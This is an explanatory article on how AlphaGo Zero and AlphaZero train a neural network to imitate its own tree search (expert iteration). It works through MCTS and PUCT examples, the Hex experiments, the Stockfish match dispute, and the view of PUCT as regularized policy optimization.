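# AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as expert iteration: training a network on its own tree search

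## Tree search, imitation and the expert iteration loop

The AI company DeepMind built AlphaGo Zero (2017), which plays Go, and AlphaZero (2018), which plays Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess). Both learned from the rules alone, without human games. Each program pairs a neural network with a tree search, a procedure that looks ahead through possible continuations to choose a move. The network guides the search and is then trained to predict the search's move choices and who won the game. A better network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, independently described the same loop and called it expert iteration. They tested it on a small board with modest computing power, so their version is easier to analyze.

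### Policies, values and ratings

The games have two players, no chance and no hidden information, and one player's win is the other's loss. A policy $\pi$ gives each legal move $a$ in a position $s$ a probability, written $\pi(a|s)$. The value of a position is the expected result of the game from there, for the player to move. That result depends on how both players will play, so a value is always defined for a particular policy. $V^{\pi}(s)$ is the value of $s$ if both players follow $\pi$, and $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$ is the value of making move $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ afterwards.

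Go has too many possible games for a computer to find perfect play by working backwards from every ending, though this would work in principle. In *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search*, Silver, Huang and colleagues (2016) estimate that Go has roughly 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game. Programs therefore have to estimate the value of a position from a tiny sample of continuations. Much of that sample comes from self-play, in which one program plays both sides.

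Elo ratings measure the strength of the resulting players. A lead of $d$ points corresponds to an expected score of $1/(1+10^{-d/400})$, so a 230-point lead means winning about 79% of games and a 50-point lead about 57%.

### One simulation of Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) grows a tree of future positions one simulation at a time, with the current position as the root. The program keeps a visit count $n(s)$ for each position $s$ in the tree. For each move $a$ from $s$, it also keeps a count $n(s,a)$ and a running total of results $r(s,a)$.

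1. **Select.** Starting at the root, the program follows the move with the highest score under a selection rule, then does the same in the next position, and so on down the tree.
2. **Expand.** When the chosen move leads to a position outside the tree, the program adds that position.
3. **Evaluate.** The program estimates the new position's value. The classic estimate is a rollout: both sides play quickly, often at random, to the end of the game.
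4. **Back up.** The program adds the result to the totals, and one to the counts, for everything along the path back to the root.

The best-known selection rule is UCT, short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees:

$$\mathrm{UCT}(s,a)=\frac{r(s,a)}{n(s,a)}+c\sqrt{\frac{\ln n(s)}{n(s,a)}}$$

The left-hand term is the move's average result so far. The right-hand term is a bonus for less-visited moves, which shrinks as a move is visited and grows slowly while the search visits other moves. The constant $c$ sets the balance between the two terms. On the opponent's turns, the same rule picks the move that looks best for the opponent.

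*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2020) works through a small example with two moves, $a$ and $b$, and $c=1$. The first simulation tries $a$ and its rollout wins; the second tries $b$ and loses. The scores are now $1+\sqrt{\ln 2}=1.83$ for $a$ and $0+\sqrt{\ln 2}=0.83$ for $b$, so the third simulation tries $a$ again, and wins. The score for $a$ then falls to 1.74 (the book prints 1.63, apparently a slip) and the score for $b$ rises to 1.05. If every later rollout through $a$ also won, $b$ would have the higher score after ten simulations, and the eleventh would try $b$ again.

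When time runs out, the program plays the most visited move at the root, not the one with the highest average result. A high average can come from a few lucky rollouts, whereas a move gets many visits only if it keeps doing well as the search retries it.

Kocsis and Szepesvári gave a theoretical argument for the rule in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*. They treated each position as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, and argued that the probability of choosing a wrong move at the root falls to zero as simulations accumulate. Shah (2019), in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Monte Carlo Tree Search*, pointed out a gap in this argument. Payouts deep in the tree drift as the search below them changes, so the averages can't be expected to settle as fast as the logarithm in the bonus requires. If a polynomial replaces the logarithm, the error probability does fall to zero, and AlphaGo Zero's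 search happens to use a bonus of that form. Later work, surveyed in *Entropic Risk-Aware Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026), extended the result to problems with chance events.

UCT's convergence in the limit guarantees little about a search of ordinary length, such as 10,000 simulations. *Bandit Algorithms for Tree Search* describes a tree $D$ moves deep on which UCT's early losses grow like a tower of $D-1$ exponentials. Real games are presumably easier for UCT than this tree.

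### Learning from a teacher, and learning without one

Tree search is slow, and it starts afresh in every position. Imitation learning can preserve what the search finds by training a fast player, the apprentice, to copy a slow, strong one, the expert. The simplest method is to collect positions from the expert's own play, record the expert's move in each, and train a classifier to predict the move from the position.

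When the apprentice plays for itself, one mistake can take it into positions that the expert would never have reached. It has no examples to guide it there, so it makes more mistakes. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) show in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that an apprentice that errs with probability $\epsilon$ on the expert's positions can make as many as $T^2\epsilon$ expected errors over $T$ moves. With a 1% error rate and 50 moves, that is up to 25 expected errors, compared with 0.5 if mistakes did not lead to more mistakes.

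Their remedy is an algorithm named DAgger, for dataset aggregation. The apprentice does the playing, the expert supplies the move it would have made in each position that comes up, and the new examples join all the earlier ones before the apprentice trains again. Under some conditions on the training loss, the best apprentice in the sequence satisfies

$$J(\hat\pi)\le J(\pi^*)+uT\epsilon_N+O(1)$$

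Here $J$ is the total cost of a policy over $T$ moves, $\pi^*$ is the expert, and $\epsilon_N$ is the smallest average error that any single policy of the learner's type could have achieved on the positions collected. The factor $u$ is an upper bound on how much one departure from the expert's choice would raise the total cost if the expert took over afterwards. While $u$ stays small, errors grow in proportion to $T$ rather than $T^2$.

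The expert's own cost $J(\pi^*)$ appears on the right-hand side, and DAgger cannot lower it. An apprentice may end up slightly better than its expert, but DAgger doesn't train it to do so, because every label is the expert's move, even when that move is a blunder. If the best available expert plays badly, the apprentice learns to play badly too, only faster.

Silver and colleagues built the 2016 AlphaGo, the first program to beat a professional at full-sized Go, by first training a network to predict human moves. They trained it on 30 million positions from human games on an online Go server, and it predicted the human move 57.0% of the time. They used this network's move probabilities to guide AlphaGo's tree search, even though further training through self-play had produced a network that won more games.

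Policy iteration is an older method that needs no teacher. It alternates between evaluation, which computes the value of every position under the current policy, and improvement, which switches to the highest-value move in each position, assuming the old policy plays the rest of the game. Van Roy (2025), in *Policy Iteration*, gives a short proof that the new policy is at least as good as the old one from every starting point. Using the new policy for one move and then reverting to the old one is at least as good as using the old one throughout, because the improvement step picks the highest-value move. Using the new policy for two moves is then at least as good as using it for one, and so on until it makes every move. A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, and each round strictly improves the value of at least one position unless the policy is already optimal, so the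 process ends at an optimal policy.

The theorem concerns a single decision maker, so in board games it covers only one player against an opponent whose policy stays fixed. It also requires exact values for every position, which are impractical to compute in any large game. Approximate policy iteration instead fits a function to the values. This gives up the strict guarantee, though the loss in performance can be small. In Van Roy's example of a queue whose server can work slowly or fast, the exact method switches to fast service at 13 waiting customers and the approximate one at 9, yet the two perform almost equally well.

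### The algorithm, line by line

Expert iteration combines the training step of imitation learning with the repeated improvement of policy iteration. It begins with an initial apprentice $\hat\pi_0$ and an expert $\pi^*_0$, a tree search guided by the apprentice. Iteration $i$ then runs as follows.

1. **Sample positions.** The apprentice $\hat\pi_{i-1}$ plays against itself, and the program draws a set of positions $S_i$ from those games.
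2. **Search each one.** The expert $\pi^*_{i-1}$ searches from every position in $S_i$ and records a training target, for example the move it chose. The pairs of position and target form the dataset $D_i$.
3. **Train the apprentice.** A new apprentice $\hat\pi_i$ learns to predict the targets in $D_i$.
4. **Rebuild the expert.** The search now takes its guidance from $\hat\pi_i$, which makes it the new expert $\pi^*_i$.

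Step 4 distinguishes this from ordinary imitation because it can raise the limit on how well the network plays, which would otherwise be fixed. The search algorithm stays the same from round to round, but it uses an updated network to decide where to look, to evaluate positions, or both.

The expert explores, and its search from a single position can find a strong line of play that the apprentice would hardly ever have tried. The apprentice generalises from thousands of these searches to positions that no search has examined, using one quick pass of a network. Anthony and colleagues identify two factors that set the pace of learning: how much stronger the expert is than the apprentice that guides it, which limits what the next apprentice can gain by copying, and how much of that extra strength the next apprentice learns. A deeper search makes the expert stronger but yields fewer examples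 per hour, and the expert's searches already take up most of the running time. However, they are easy to divide among machines, since the result of each fits in well under a kilobyte.

In the basic version of expert iteration, each iteration discards the old dataset. The online version keeps it and trains on all the data collected so far, so each iteration can run fewer new searches and the expert improves more often. Online expert iteration is DAgger with an added step that rebuilds the expert. The drawback of keeping old data is that some labels come from earlier, weaker experts.

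In *Policy Gradient Search*, Anthony, Nishihara and colleagues (2019) classify the loop as a form of approximate policy iteration. The textbook method improves a policy by looking one move ahead, while a tree search looks many moves ahead. The four steps do not guarantee that the search plays better than the network guiding it, or that the network keeps enough of what the search found, so the case for the Hex system depends on experiments.

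### Two ways to copy a search

Hex is played on a rhombus of hexagonal cells, where two players take turns placing stones. Black tries to link the north and south edges, and White tries to link the west and east edges. Only one player can succeed. The experiments used a 9×9 board, and the searches ran 10,000 simulations per move unless stated otherwise.

Before closing the loop, Anthony and colleagues checked how well a network could imitate plain MCTS, with random rollouts and no network guidance. They collected 100,000 positions, each from a different game to avoid near-duplicates, and compared two training targets. The obvious one is the chosen move $a^*$, the move with the most visits, which gives the loss

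$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{chosen}}=-\log \pi(a^*|s)$$

The alternative is the whole visit distribution, meaning the share of simulations that went to each move at the root:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{visits}}=-\sum_a \frac{n(s,a)}{n(s)}\log \pi(a|s)$$

The network trained on visit distributions was 50±13 Elo stronger than the one trained on chosen moves when both played their most probable move. The two predicted the expert's move about equally well, with error rates of 47.7% and 47.0% respectively.

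Anthony and colleagues' explanation is that the networks make different mistakes. Suppose the search splits its simulations 5,100 to 4,900 between two moves in one position and 9,900 to 100 in another, and a network puts 90% of its probability on the less visited move in both. The chosen-move loss is 2.30 in both positions, while the visit-distribution loss is 1.23 in the close one and 2.28 in the clear one. Training on visits therefore directs the network's limited capacity toward positions where a wrong choice is likely to matter, and penalizes mistakes in near-ties less. This assumes that a near-tie in visits means a near-tie in strength, which may not hold in a short search.

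The loop gives a further reason to record moves that the search almost chose. The apprentice's probabilities become the prior for the next search, the weight each move has before any simulation has tried it. A move that comes a close second now may turn out best once the expert is stronger. A network trained only on the chosen moves learns to give such a move almost no probability, so the next search is slow to try it. Silver and colleagues suspected something similar in Go, that the network trained on human moves guided the search better because people's moves spread over several promising options, while training on results alone concentrates on one.

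Three more batches of 100,000 positions, collected from the apprentice's own play as in DAgger, added 120 Elo. The final network, playing without search, won 87 of 162 games against the 10,000-simulation search it was trained to imitate. The two were about equally strong, which is about where one would expect a network imitating a fixed teacher to stop improving.

### Closing the loop on a 9×9 board

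To turn this apprentice into a better expert, Anthony and colleagues added a bonus to the selection rule:

$$\mathrm{UCT}(s,a)+w_a\,\frac{\hat\pi(a|s)}{n(s,a)+1}$$

With $w_a=100$, a move to which the network gives probability 0.3 starts with a bonus of 30, while average results lie between 0 and 1. After 99 visits the bonus is down to 0.3. The network's probabilities therefore largely determine which moves are searched early on, and accumulated results can outweigh them later. This weight is close to the average number of simulations per move at the root.

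The guided search won 97% of games against plain MCTS. The network halved the search's speed, but this makes little difference to the result, since plain MCTS with twice as many simulations won only 56% of games against plain MCTS with the original number.

Anthony and colleagues next compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, the method that had improved the 2016 AlphaGo's policy through self-play. REINFORCE uses no search during training. The network plays complete games, and the update makes the winner's moves more probable and the loser's less probable. Both methods started from the best imitation network and used the same architecture, without value estimates. Averaged over five training runs, expert iteration reached stronger policies with fewer network evaluations, and its runs differed little from one another. Anthony and colleagues credit the search, which explores several replies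 to each move and so keeps plans from being tuned to one current opponent. The online version of expert iteration clearly beat the basic one, and keeping all the old data seemed slightly better than keeping only the latest 243,000 moves. Because every run began from a good imitation network, the experiment compares how the methods improve beyond a teacher and doesn't test learning from scratch.

A policy network narrows the search, and a value network can shorten it by judging positions without relying only on noisy rollouts. Training a value network takes more than 100,000 independent game results, too many for the slow expert to produce, so the group used results from the apprentice's games instead. They ran the loop with a policy network alone until they had about 550,000 positions, then added a value output and generated another 7.4 million expert moves. Given equal time, this version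 ended up much stronger than a run that continued without value estimates. In these longer runs, later apprentices playing without search comfortably beat experts from earlier in training. Imitating a fixed expert gives no reason to expect this result, which is the paper's most direct evidence that the loop had raised the limit on the apprentice's strength.

For an outside opponent they took MoHex 1.0, the latest publicly available version of a program line that had won every Computer Olympiad Hex tournament since 2009. MoHex adds hand-built Hex knowledge to its tree search, including a theorem prover that discards provably inferior moves. The trained system, always at 10,000 simulations per move, won

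- 75.3% of games against MoHex at 10,000 simulations on default settings;
- 59.3% against MoHex at 100,000 simulations;
- 55.6% against MoHex with four seconds per move and its endgame solver running in parallel.

MoHex took more than six times as long per move in the last two matches. The margin in the last match was small. If that match had 162 games, like the 100,000-simulation one, the score was 90 to 72, and two equal players would produce a gap at least that wide in roughly one match out of six.

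MoHex 1.0 was also weaker than its successor, MoHex 2.0, by about 250 Elo on an 11×11 board and usually a little less on smaller ones. Anthony and colleagues could not obtain a working copy of MoHex 2.0. (An earlier version of their paper mistakenly named it as the opponent because they had relied on out-of-date documentation.) They concluded that their system was competitive with the state of the art, but they could not say whether it was stronger, particularly on the larger boards used in tournaments. That caution seems right because a 75.3% win rate corresponds to a lead of only about 190 Elo, so MoHex 2.0 might well have won the match with equal simulations.

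Two years later, *Policy Gradient Search* applied expert iteration to 9×9 Hex with a different kind of expert, a search that adjusts a copy of the network during each game instead of building a tree. Using 800 simulations per move, a system trained with this expert beat MoHex 2.0, which used 10,000, by 375 games to 273. A control system, trained with a flat search that adapts only the first move of each simulation, lost to the same opponent by 540 to 108. These results put the two systems about 335 Elo apart. Yet when Anthony and colleagues gave both searches the same network, the adaptive one was only about 65 Elo stronger on average. Most of the gap had built up over training, as each slightly better expert produced a slightly better apprentice. The same loop with MCTS as the expert produced stronger networks than either search did.

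## How AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero learn from their own search

AlphaGo Zero ran the loop on the full 19×19 Go board, starting from random weights, whereas the Hex experiments used a small board and started from a network already trained to imitate a plain search. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) gives enough detail to follow a single position from the search to the training data.

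### One network with two outputs

The 2016 AlphaGo had separate policy and value networks. AlphaGo Zero has one network $f_\theta$, where $\theta$ stands for all its adjustable weights, and a single pass through it gives both outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p},v)=f_\theta(s)$$

The vector $\mathbf{p}$ holds a probability for each of the 361 points on the board and for passing. The number $v$ estimates the result for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. The input is a stack of 17 grids. Eight show the current player's stones in the present position and the seven before it, eight show the opponent's, and one shows whose turn it is. The network needs the history because Go forbids repeating an earlier position.

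Most of the network is a tower of 20 or 40 residual blocks, which both outputs share. Each block is a group of layers that adds its output to its input, which makes very deep networks easier to train. Silver and colleagues trained several networks on the same self-play games to measure the effect of this design. Residual blocks added over 600 Elo compared with the older design, and merging the two networks into one added about 600 more, though the merged network predicted moves slightly less well.

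### PUCT and a three-move example

The search follows the same four steps as plain MCTS, but AlphaGo Zero plays no rollouts. When a simulation reaches a new position, the network evaluates it once. The search backs up $v$ and stores the move probabilities as priors $P(s,a)$. Further simulations choose the move with the highest score under PUCT:

$$\mathrm{PUCT}(s,a)=Q(s,a)+c_{\text{puct}}\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b n(s,b)}}{1+n(s,a)}$$

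Here $Q(s,a)$ is the average value from the simulations that went through the move, or zero if there have been none. The sum counts visits to all the moves from $s$, and $c_{\text{puct}}$ sets the amount of exploration. The network's bonus for a move could only shrink in the Hex system, but under PUCT it grows again while the search visits other moves, at a rate proportional to the move's prior.

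Suppose moves A, B and C have priors 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and true values 0, 0 and 1. Let $c_{\text{puct}}=1$, and let every simulation return the true value of the move it tries. All scores start at zero, and the tie goes to A because it has the highest prior.

| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | A |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | B |
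| 3 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.28 | A |
| 4 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.35 | C |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 1.20 | C |

From then on C scores above 1, while A and B are still below 0.75 at the twentieth simulation. The final visit counts are 2 for A, 1 for B and 17 for C. A would not get its next visit until simulation 40.

The visit distribution is therefore 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85. A player who drew moves from the priors would have an expected value of 0.2, and one who drew them from the visit distribution would have 0.85. The network can learn this improvement by training on the visit distribution. The example is favorable to the search, since a real network returns rough estimates, and a search that stopped after three simulations would never have visited C.

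### The training target and the loss

AlphaGo Zero converts visit counts into move probabilities with a temperature $\tau$:

$$\pi(a|s)=\frac{n(s,a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b n(s,b)^{1/\tau}}$$

At $\tau=1$ this is the plain visit distribution. Lower temperatures shift probability toward the most visited move. At $\tau=0.5$, C's share in the example rises from 0.85 to 0.98, and as $\tau$ approaches zero, the most visited move's probability approaches 1. The program draws the first 30 moves of each self-play game at $\tau=1$, so that the games vary, and then always plays the most visited move. The paper uses the same symbol $\pi$ for the probabilities that choose the move and for the training target. Taken literally, this means that the targets after move 30 put all their probability on a single move.

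When the game ends, every position in it gets a result $z$, which is 1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 otherwise. The network then trains on the position, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ and $z$ to reduce the loss

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}+c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

- $(z-v)^2$ is the error of the value estimate. If $v$ was 0.2, the term is 0.64 after a win and 1.44 after a loss. One result says little, but over many similar positions the best $v$ is the average result, which is 0.2 if the player to move wins 60% of them.
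- $-\boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p}$ is the visit-distribution loss from the Hex experiments. In the three-move example it starts at 1.50 and reaches its minimum, 0.52, when the network's probabilities equal the visit shares.
- $c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$ penalizes large weights, which discourages the network from memorizing its training games. The constant $c$ is 0.0001.

Since the search chooses the moves for both sides in every game, $z$ measures how positions turn out under the search's play. The policy and value targets therefore both describe the search's play.

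### Self-play, noise and the 55% test

Self-play, training and evaluation run in parallel. The best player so far produces games in batches of 25,000, using 1,600 simulations per move, which take about 0.4 seconds. It resigns games that look lost to save time, but plays a tenth of its games to the end to check that fewer than 5% of resignations are in games it could have won. Training uses random positions from the most recent 500,000 games, so data from much weaker players eventually drops out.

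A search guided by its own network could keep neglecting a good move because the prior is tiny, and then train the network to neglect it too. AlphaGo Zero counters this by mixing noise into the priors at the root:

$$P(s,a)=0.75\,p_a+0.25\,\eta_a$$

The numbers $\eta_a$ come from a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random shares that add up to one. With the setting used for Go, 0.03, a few moves get most of the noise. If the network gives a move probability 0.001 and its noise share is 0.4, the search starts with a prior of about 0.10 for that move. This is high enough for the search to explore the move, and if the move is bad, its low values soon shift the search to other moves.

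After every 1,000 training steps, the new network plays 400 games against the current best and replaces it only if it wins more than 55%. An equally strong network would pass by luck about one time in fifty, and one that was 20 Elo stronger would still pass less than one time in five. Small gains therefore usually have to accumulate over several checkpoints before a new network takes over generating the self-play games.

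### AlphaGo Zero's two runs

The first run used 20 residual blocks, lasted about three days and produced 4.9 million games. After 36 hours the program was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0 under the time controls of the Lee Sedol match. It ran on four TPUs, Google's chips for neural networks, while AlphaGo Lee used 48. Not all of the improvement came from the training loop, because the better network design alone was worth about 1,200 Elo.

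For the second run, DeepMind doubled the number of blocks and trained for about 40 days, on 29 million games. This time AlphaGo Zero played AlphaGo Master, which had beaten leading professionals 60–0 online, and won 89–11. Master used the same learning algorithm and network design, but it started from human games and kept hand-built input features and rollouts. Because the two programs had so much else in common, this match is the better evidence that AlphaGo Zero could do without human knowledge.

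Silver and colleagues also trained a network of the 20-block design to imitate human games. It predicted professionals' moves 54.3% of the time, compared with 49.0% for the self-play network, yet the self-play program was beating the one trained on human games within the first 24 hours of training. The self-play network was also better at predicting who had won professional games, with a mean squared error of 0.177 against 0.207. (These figures come from the manuscript's table, but one sentence in its text reverses the comparison.) Agreement with strong players' moves is therefore a poor measure of strength once a program plays differently from them. AlphaGo Zero also mastered ladders, capturing sequences that can run across the whole board, late in training, although they are among the first things human beginners learn.

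### What AlphaZero changed

In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) extended the method to chess and shogi by removing the parts that suited only Go and simplifying the rest.

- A draw counts as $z=0$, so $v$ estimates the expected result instead of the chance of winning.
- AlphaZero makes no use of board symmetry. Go looks the same under eight rotations and reflections, and AlphaGo Zero had turned each position into eight training examples. Chess has no such symmetry, since pawns only move forward.
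- It keeps one network, updates it continually and always generates games with the latest weights. The 55% test is gone.

AlphaZero uses nearly the same settings for all three games. The main exception is the root noise, which depends on each game's typical number of legal moves. Each search in training uses 800 simulations, half as many as AlphaGo Zero. Matthew Lai, one of AlphaZero's developers, later posted the configuration in *Alphazero news* (2018), a thread on a chess programming forum. The posted configuration has a window of one million games, twice AlphaGo Zero's.

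DeepMind used 5,000 first-generation TPUs to produce AlphaZero's self-play games. The 2017 preprint lists another 64 second-generation TPUs for training the networks, while the 2018 *Science* version, *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, lists 16. Training took nine hours for chess and 12 for shogi. For Go, the preprint reports 34 hours and the *Science* version reports 13 days. The times are short because DeepMind used so many chips; nine hours on 5,000 chips is about five years on one.

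AlphaZero's opponents were Stockfish, the 2016 world champion chess program, Elmo, the 2017 champion shogi program, and the three-day version of AlphaGo Zero.

| Game and opponent | 2017 preprint, 100 games each | 2018 *Science* paper |
|---|---|---|
| Chess, Stockfish | 28 wins, 72 draws, 0 losses | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi, Elmo | 90 wins, 2 draws, 8 losses | won 91.2% |
| Go, AlphaGo Zero | 60 wins, 40 losses | won 61% |

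The Go result suggests that the loop works without the 55% test and without using the board's symmetry. It doesn't show how much each change helped or hurt, because the amount of training data also differed. Both programs trained for 700,000 steps, but AlphaZero used 4,096 positions per step and AlphaGo Zero used 2,048.

### The dispute over the Stockfish match

The 2017 chess result drew immediate objections to the way DeepMind had set up Stockfish. In Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess*, an article on Chess.com, Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers, objected that both programs had exactly one minute per move, so Stockfish could not use its code for spending extra time at critical moments. He also said that the version was a year old and ran on more parallel threads than anyone had tested properly, and that its hash table, the shared memory where the threads store positions they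 have already evaluated, was too small. He expected far more draws under normal conditions. The blog post *truth from zero* (2017) adds that Stockfish played without its usual opening book or its tables of perfect endgame play.

In their match, AlphaZero ran on one machine with four TPUs, and Stockfish had 64 threads. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura complained that AlphaZero had a Google supercomputer while Stockfish had something like a laptop, but that describes the training hardware better than the match hardware.

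The 2018 paper addressed most of this with a new 1,000-game match. Each side had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move, and Stockfish ran on 44 processor cores, as in its championship. ChessBase, a chess software and news company, reports that Stockfish also had endgame tables and 32 gigabytes of hash memory, up from 1 gigabyte. AlphaZero won clearly. It also won separate matches against a newer Stockfish and against one with a strong opening book, and it still beat Stockfish with a tenth of the thinking time.

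However, Romstad was right about the draws, whose share rose from 72% to 84%. AlphaZero's score fell from 64% to 57.5%, which cut its lead from about 100 Elo points to about 52. ChessBase called the two results roughly the same and put the rematch at +104 Elo, but that figure doesn't fit the published wins and losses. The 2017 conditions probably exaggerated AlphaZero's lead but did not change who won.

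A rematch on a single machine would not be neutral, because AlphaZero is built for TPUs and Stockfish can't use them. Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero searches about 60,000 positions per second and Stockfish about 60 million. The 2017 preprint offers a reason why the slower search can compete. A neural network sometimes misjudges a position badly. MCTS averages many evaluations, so such errors tend to cancel, whereas Stockfish's alpha-beta search relies on the best line for each side and can carry one large error to the root.

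### How close is this to the Hex system?

Anthony and colleagues compare AlphaGo Zero with their own system in an appendix. Both systems train the policy on visit distributions, but they differ in much else.

| | AlphaGo Zero | Hex system |
|---|---|---|
| Who plays the games that supply positions | The search; every position is used | Mostly the apprentice; one position per game |
| Source of value targets | Results of the search's games | Results of the apprentice's games |
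| Rollouts | None | Yes, averaged with the value network |
| Retraining | Continues from the current weights | Starts from fresh weights each iteration |
| Test of new players | More than 55% of 400 games | None |
| Root noise | Dirichlet noise | None; the UCT bonus ensures every root move gets a try |
| Training compute | About 100,000 times the Hex system's | Modest |

Most of these differences follow from the last row. Searching every move of every game takes a lot of computation, but each search provides both a policy target and the next move in a game whose result trains the value output. The Hex group did not have the computation to play enough of these games, so it used results from games played by the apprentice. Its value network therefore learned to predict results for a weaker player than the one its policy network was imitating. The Hex group had also found that testing new players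 was unnecessary as well as too computationally demanding, and AlphaZero later dropped that step too.

Anthony and colleagues give the order of events in a footnote. DeepMind submitted the AlphaGo Zero paper first. Anthony and colleagues then published the original version of their Hex paper, with policy networks only, before AlphaGo Zero appeared in October 2017. They had developed their value networks by then, but published them afterwards. Neither group could have copied the core idea from the other's published work. DeepMind's 2017 AlphaZero preprint cites the Hex paper as a success for "*AlphaZero*-like policy iteration" that improved on the state of the art, a stronger claim than Anthony and colleagues made for their own system.

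### Expert iteration or policy iteration?

DeepMind describes AlphaGo Zero's training loop as policy iteration. The search improves the policy, the results of games played with the search evaluate the improved policy, and the network is trained to match both the search's move choices and the game results. The term "expert iteration" describes the same steps but emphasizes imitating a teacher.

Policy iteration and expert iteration differ mainly in that policy iteration needs an evaluation step, while expert iteration can run without a value network, as the Hex system did at first. That system's search still evaluated positions, but it used rollouts and discarded each result after using it once. The general idea of expert iteration also doesn't specify whether the search or the apprentice plays the games, so it covers AlphaGo Zero, where the search plays them, though the published algorithm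 samples positions from the apprentice. The two names are best read as descriptions of one family of methods. *Dual Policy Iteration* (Sun, Gordon and colleagues, 2018) treats them this way, grouping both systems as approximate policy iteration with a fast policy and a slow one that train each other.

Parts of the loop are older than either system. Silver and colleagues cite classification-based policy iteration, which Lagoudakis and Parr introduced in 2003. The method runs many rollouts for each move, labels the move with the best average result as correct and the others as wrong, trains a policy on those labels, and uses that policy in the next rollouts. The policy thus already learns from a search that it guides, but the search is simple and the labels record only which move was best. A later version added a learned value function and achieved state-of-the-art results in Tetris, but it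 relied on hand-built features and linear functions.

Guo and colleagues (2014) trained deep networks to imitate MCTS in Atari video games. The search never used these networks, so it did not improve as they learned. According to Anthony and colleagues, the networks played much worse than the search even after training on 800,000 examples.

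## When training on visit counts improves the policy

Training on visit counts makes the network stronger if four conditions hold:

1. The search plays better than the network that guides it.
2. The values that the search relies on are accurate enough to rank the moves.
3. The network can learn to reproduce the search's move probabilities.
4. What it learns carries over to positions that no search has examined.

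The algorithm guarantees none of these. Silver and colleagues call the search a policy improvement operator because its probabilities usually lead to much stronger moves than the network's own. They observed this in their program but did not prove it.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without its search

Silver and colleagues rated the final AlphaGo Zero network with and without search. With five seconds of search per move, it reached 5,185 Elo. Without search, always playing its most probable move, it reached 3,055. A gap of 2,130 Elo points means that the network alone would win about one game in 200,000 against the version with search. The network alone was still nearly as strong as the AlphaGo version that beat the European champion Fan Hui in 2015, which was rated 3,144 with search.

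The gap is strong evidence that search improves on the finished network, but weaker evidence about the training targets. The five-second searches were about twelve times as long as the training searches in the shorter run, and the rating depends only on the move played, while many of the targets spread probability over several moves. We also can't infer much from the gap about the start of training, when the network's values were close to random.

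The same figures give some indication of how well the network can reproduce the search. The network began with random moves and learned a great deal, but after 40 days of training to predict the search, it was still far weaker than the search.

### What the visit counts approximate

PUCT, AlphaGo Zero's rule for choosing the next move to explore, began as a handmade formula. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it approximately solves a well-defined problem. Let $p_a$ be the prior of move $a$, $q_a$ its average value in the search, $n_a$ its visit count, $N$ the total number of visits and $|A|$ the number of legal moves. Define

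$$w_a=\frac{1+n_a}{|A|+N},\qquad \lambda_N=\frac{c\sqrt N}{|A|+N}$$

The share $w_a$ is the visit distribution with one extra visit per move, which avoids division by zero. The PUCT score then becomes

$$q_a+\lambda_N\frac{p_a}{w_a}$$

Now consider the policy $y$ that has the highest expected search value after a penalty for leaving the prior:

$$\bar\pi=\arg\max_y\left[\sum_a q_a y_a-\lambda_N\sum_a p_a\log\frac{p_a}{y_a}\right]$$

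The second sum is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. It is zero when $y$ equals the prior, and it grows without limit as $y$ takes all the probability away from a move that the prior allows. Raising $y_a$ slightly changes the objective at the rate $q_a+\lambda_N p_a/y_a$. At the best policy this rate must be the same for every move, or shifting probability between two moves would help. Calling the common rate $\alpha$ and solving for $y_a$ gives

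$$\bar\pi(a)=\frac{\lambda_N\,p_a}{\alpha-q_a}$$

with $\alpha$ set so that the probabilities add up to one.

The rate is the PUCT score with $y_a$ in place of $w_a$. Each simulation therefore goes to the move with the highest current rate, and the visit distribution follows $\bar\pi$ as the search proceeds. The penalty weight $\lambda_N$ shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt N$, so a short search stays near the prior, while longer searches rely more on their values.

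In the three-move example, with priors 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and values 0, 0 and 1, $\lambda_N$ is 0.194 and $\alpha$ is 1.046 after 20 simulations. The exact solution gives the moves probabilities of 0.093, 0.056 and 0.851, close to their visit shares of 0.10, 0.05 and 0.85. After 800 simulations, the solution would give the third move, C, a probability of about 0.97.

In this form, the prior is one of the candidate policies and has no penalty, so the best candidate, $\bar\pi$, must have at least as high an expected search value as the prior. This makes $\bar\pi$ at least as good as the prior if the search values are correct, but errors in those values can make it worse.

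The visit distribution gets this benefit only as far as it matches $\bar\pi$. Grill and colleagues prove that

$$\max_a|\bar\pi(a)-w_a|\le\frac{|A|-1}{|A|+N}$$

In the example, the bound is 0.087 and the largest actual difference is 0.069. For an opening position in Go, with 362 legal moves and 1,600 simulations, the bound is 0.18. With 18 moves and five simulations it is 0.74, which rules out very little. The proof also assumes that $\bar\pi$ stays fixed during the search, but in practice it shifts as the values change and the penalty shrinks. So the bound is better read as a guide to how many simulations are enough than as a guarantee for a real search.

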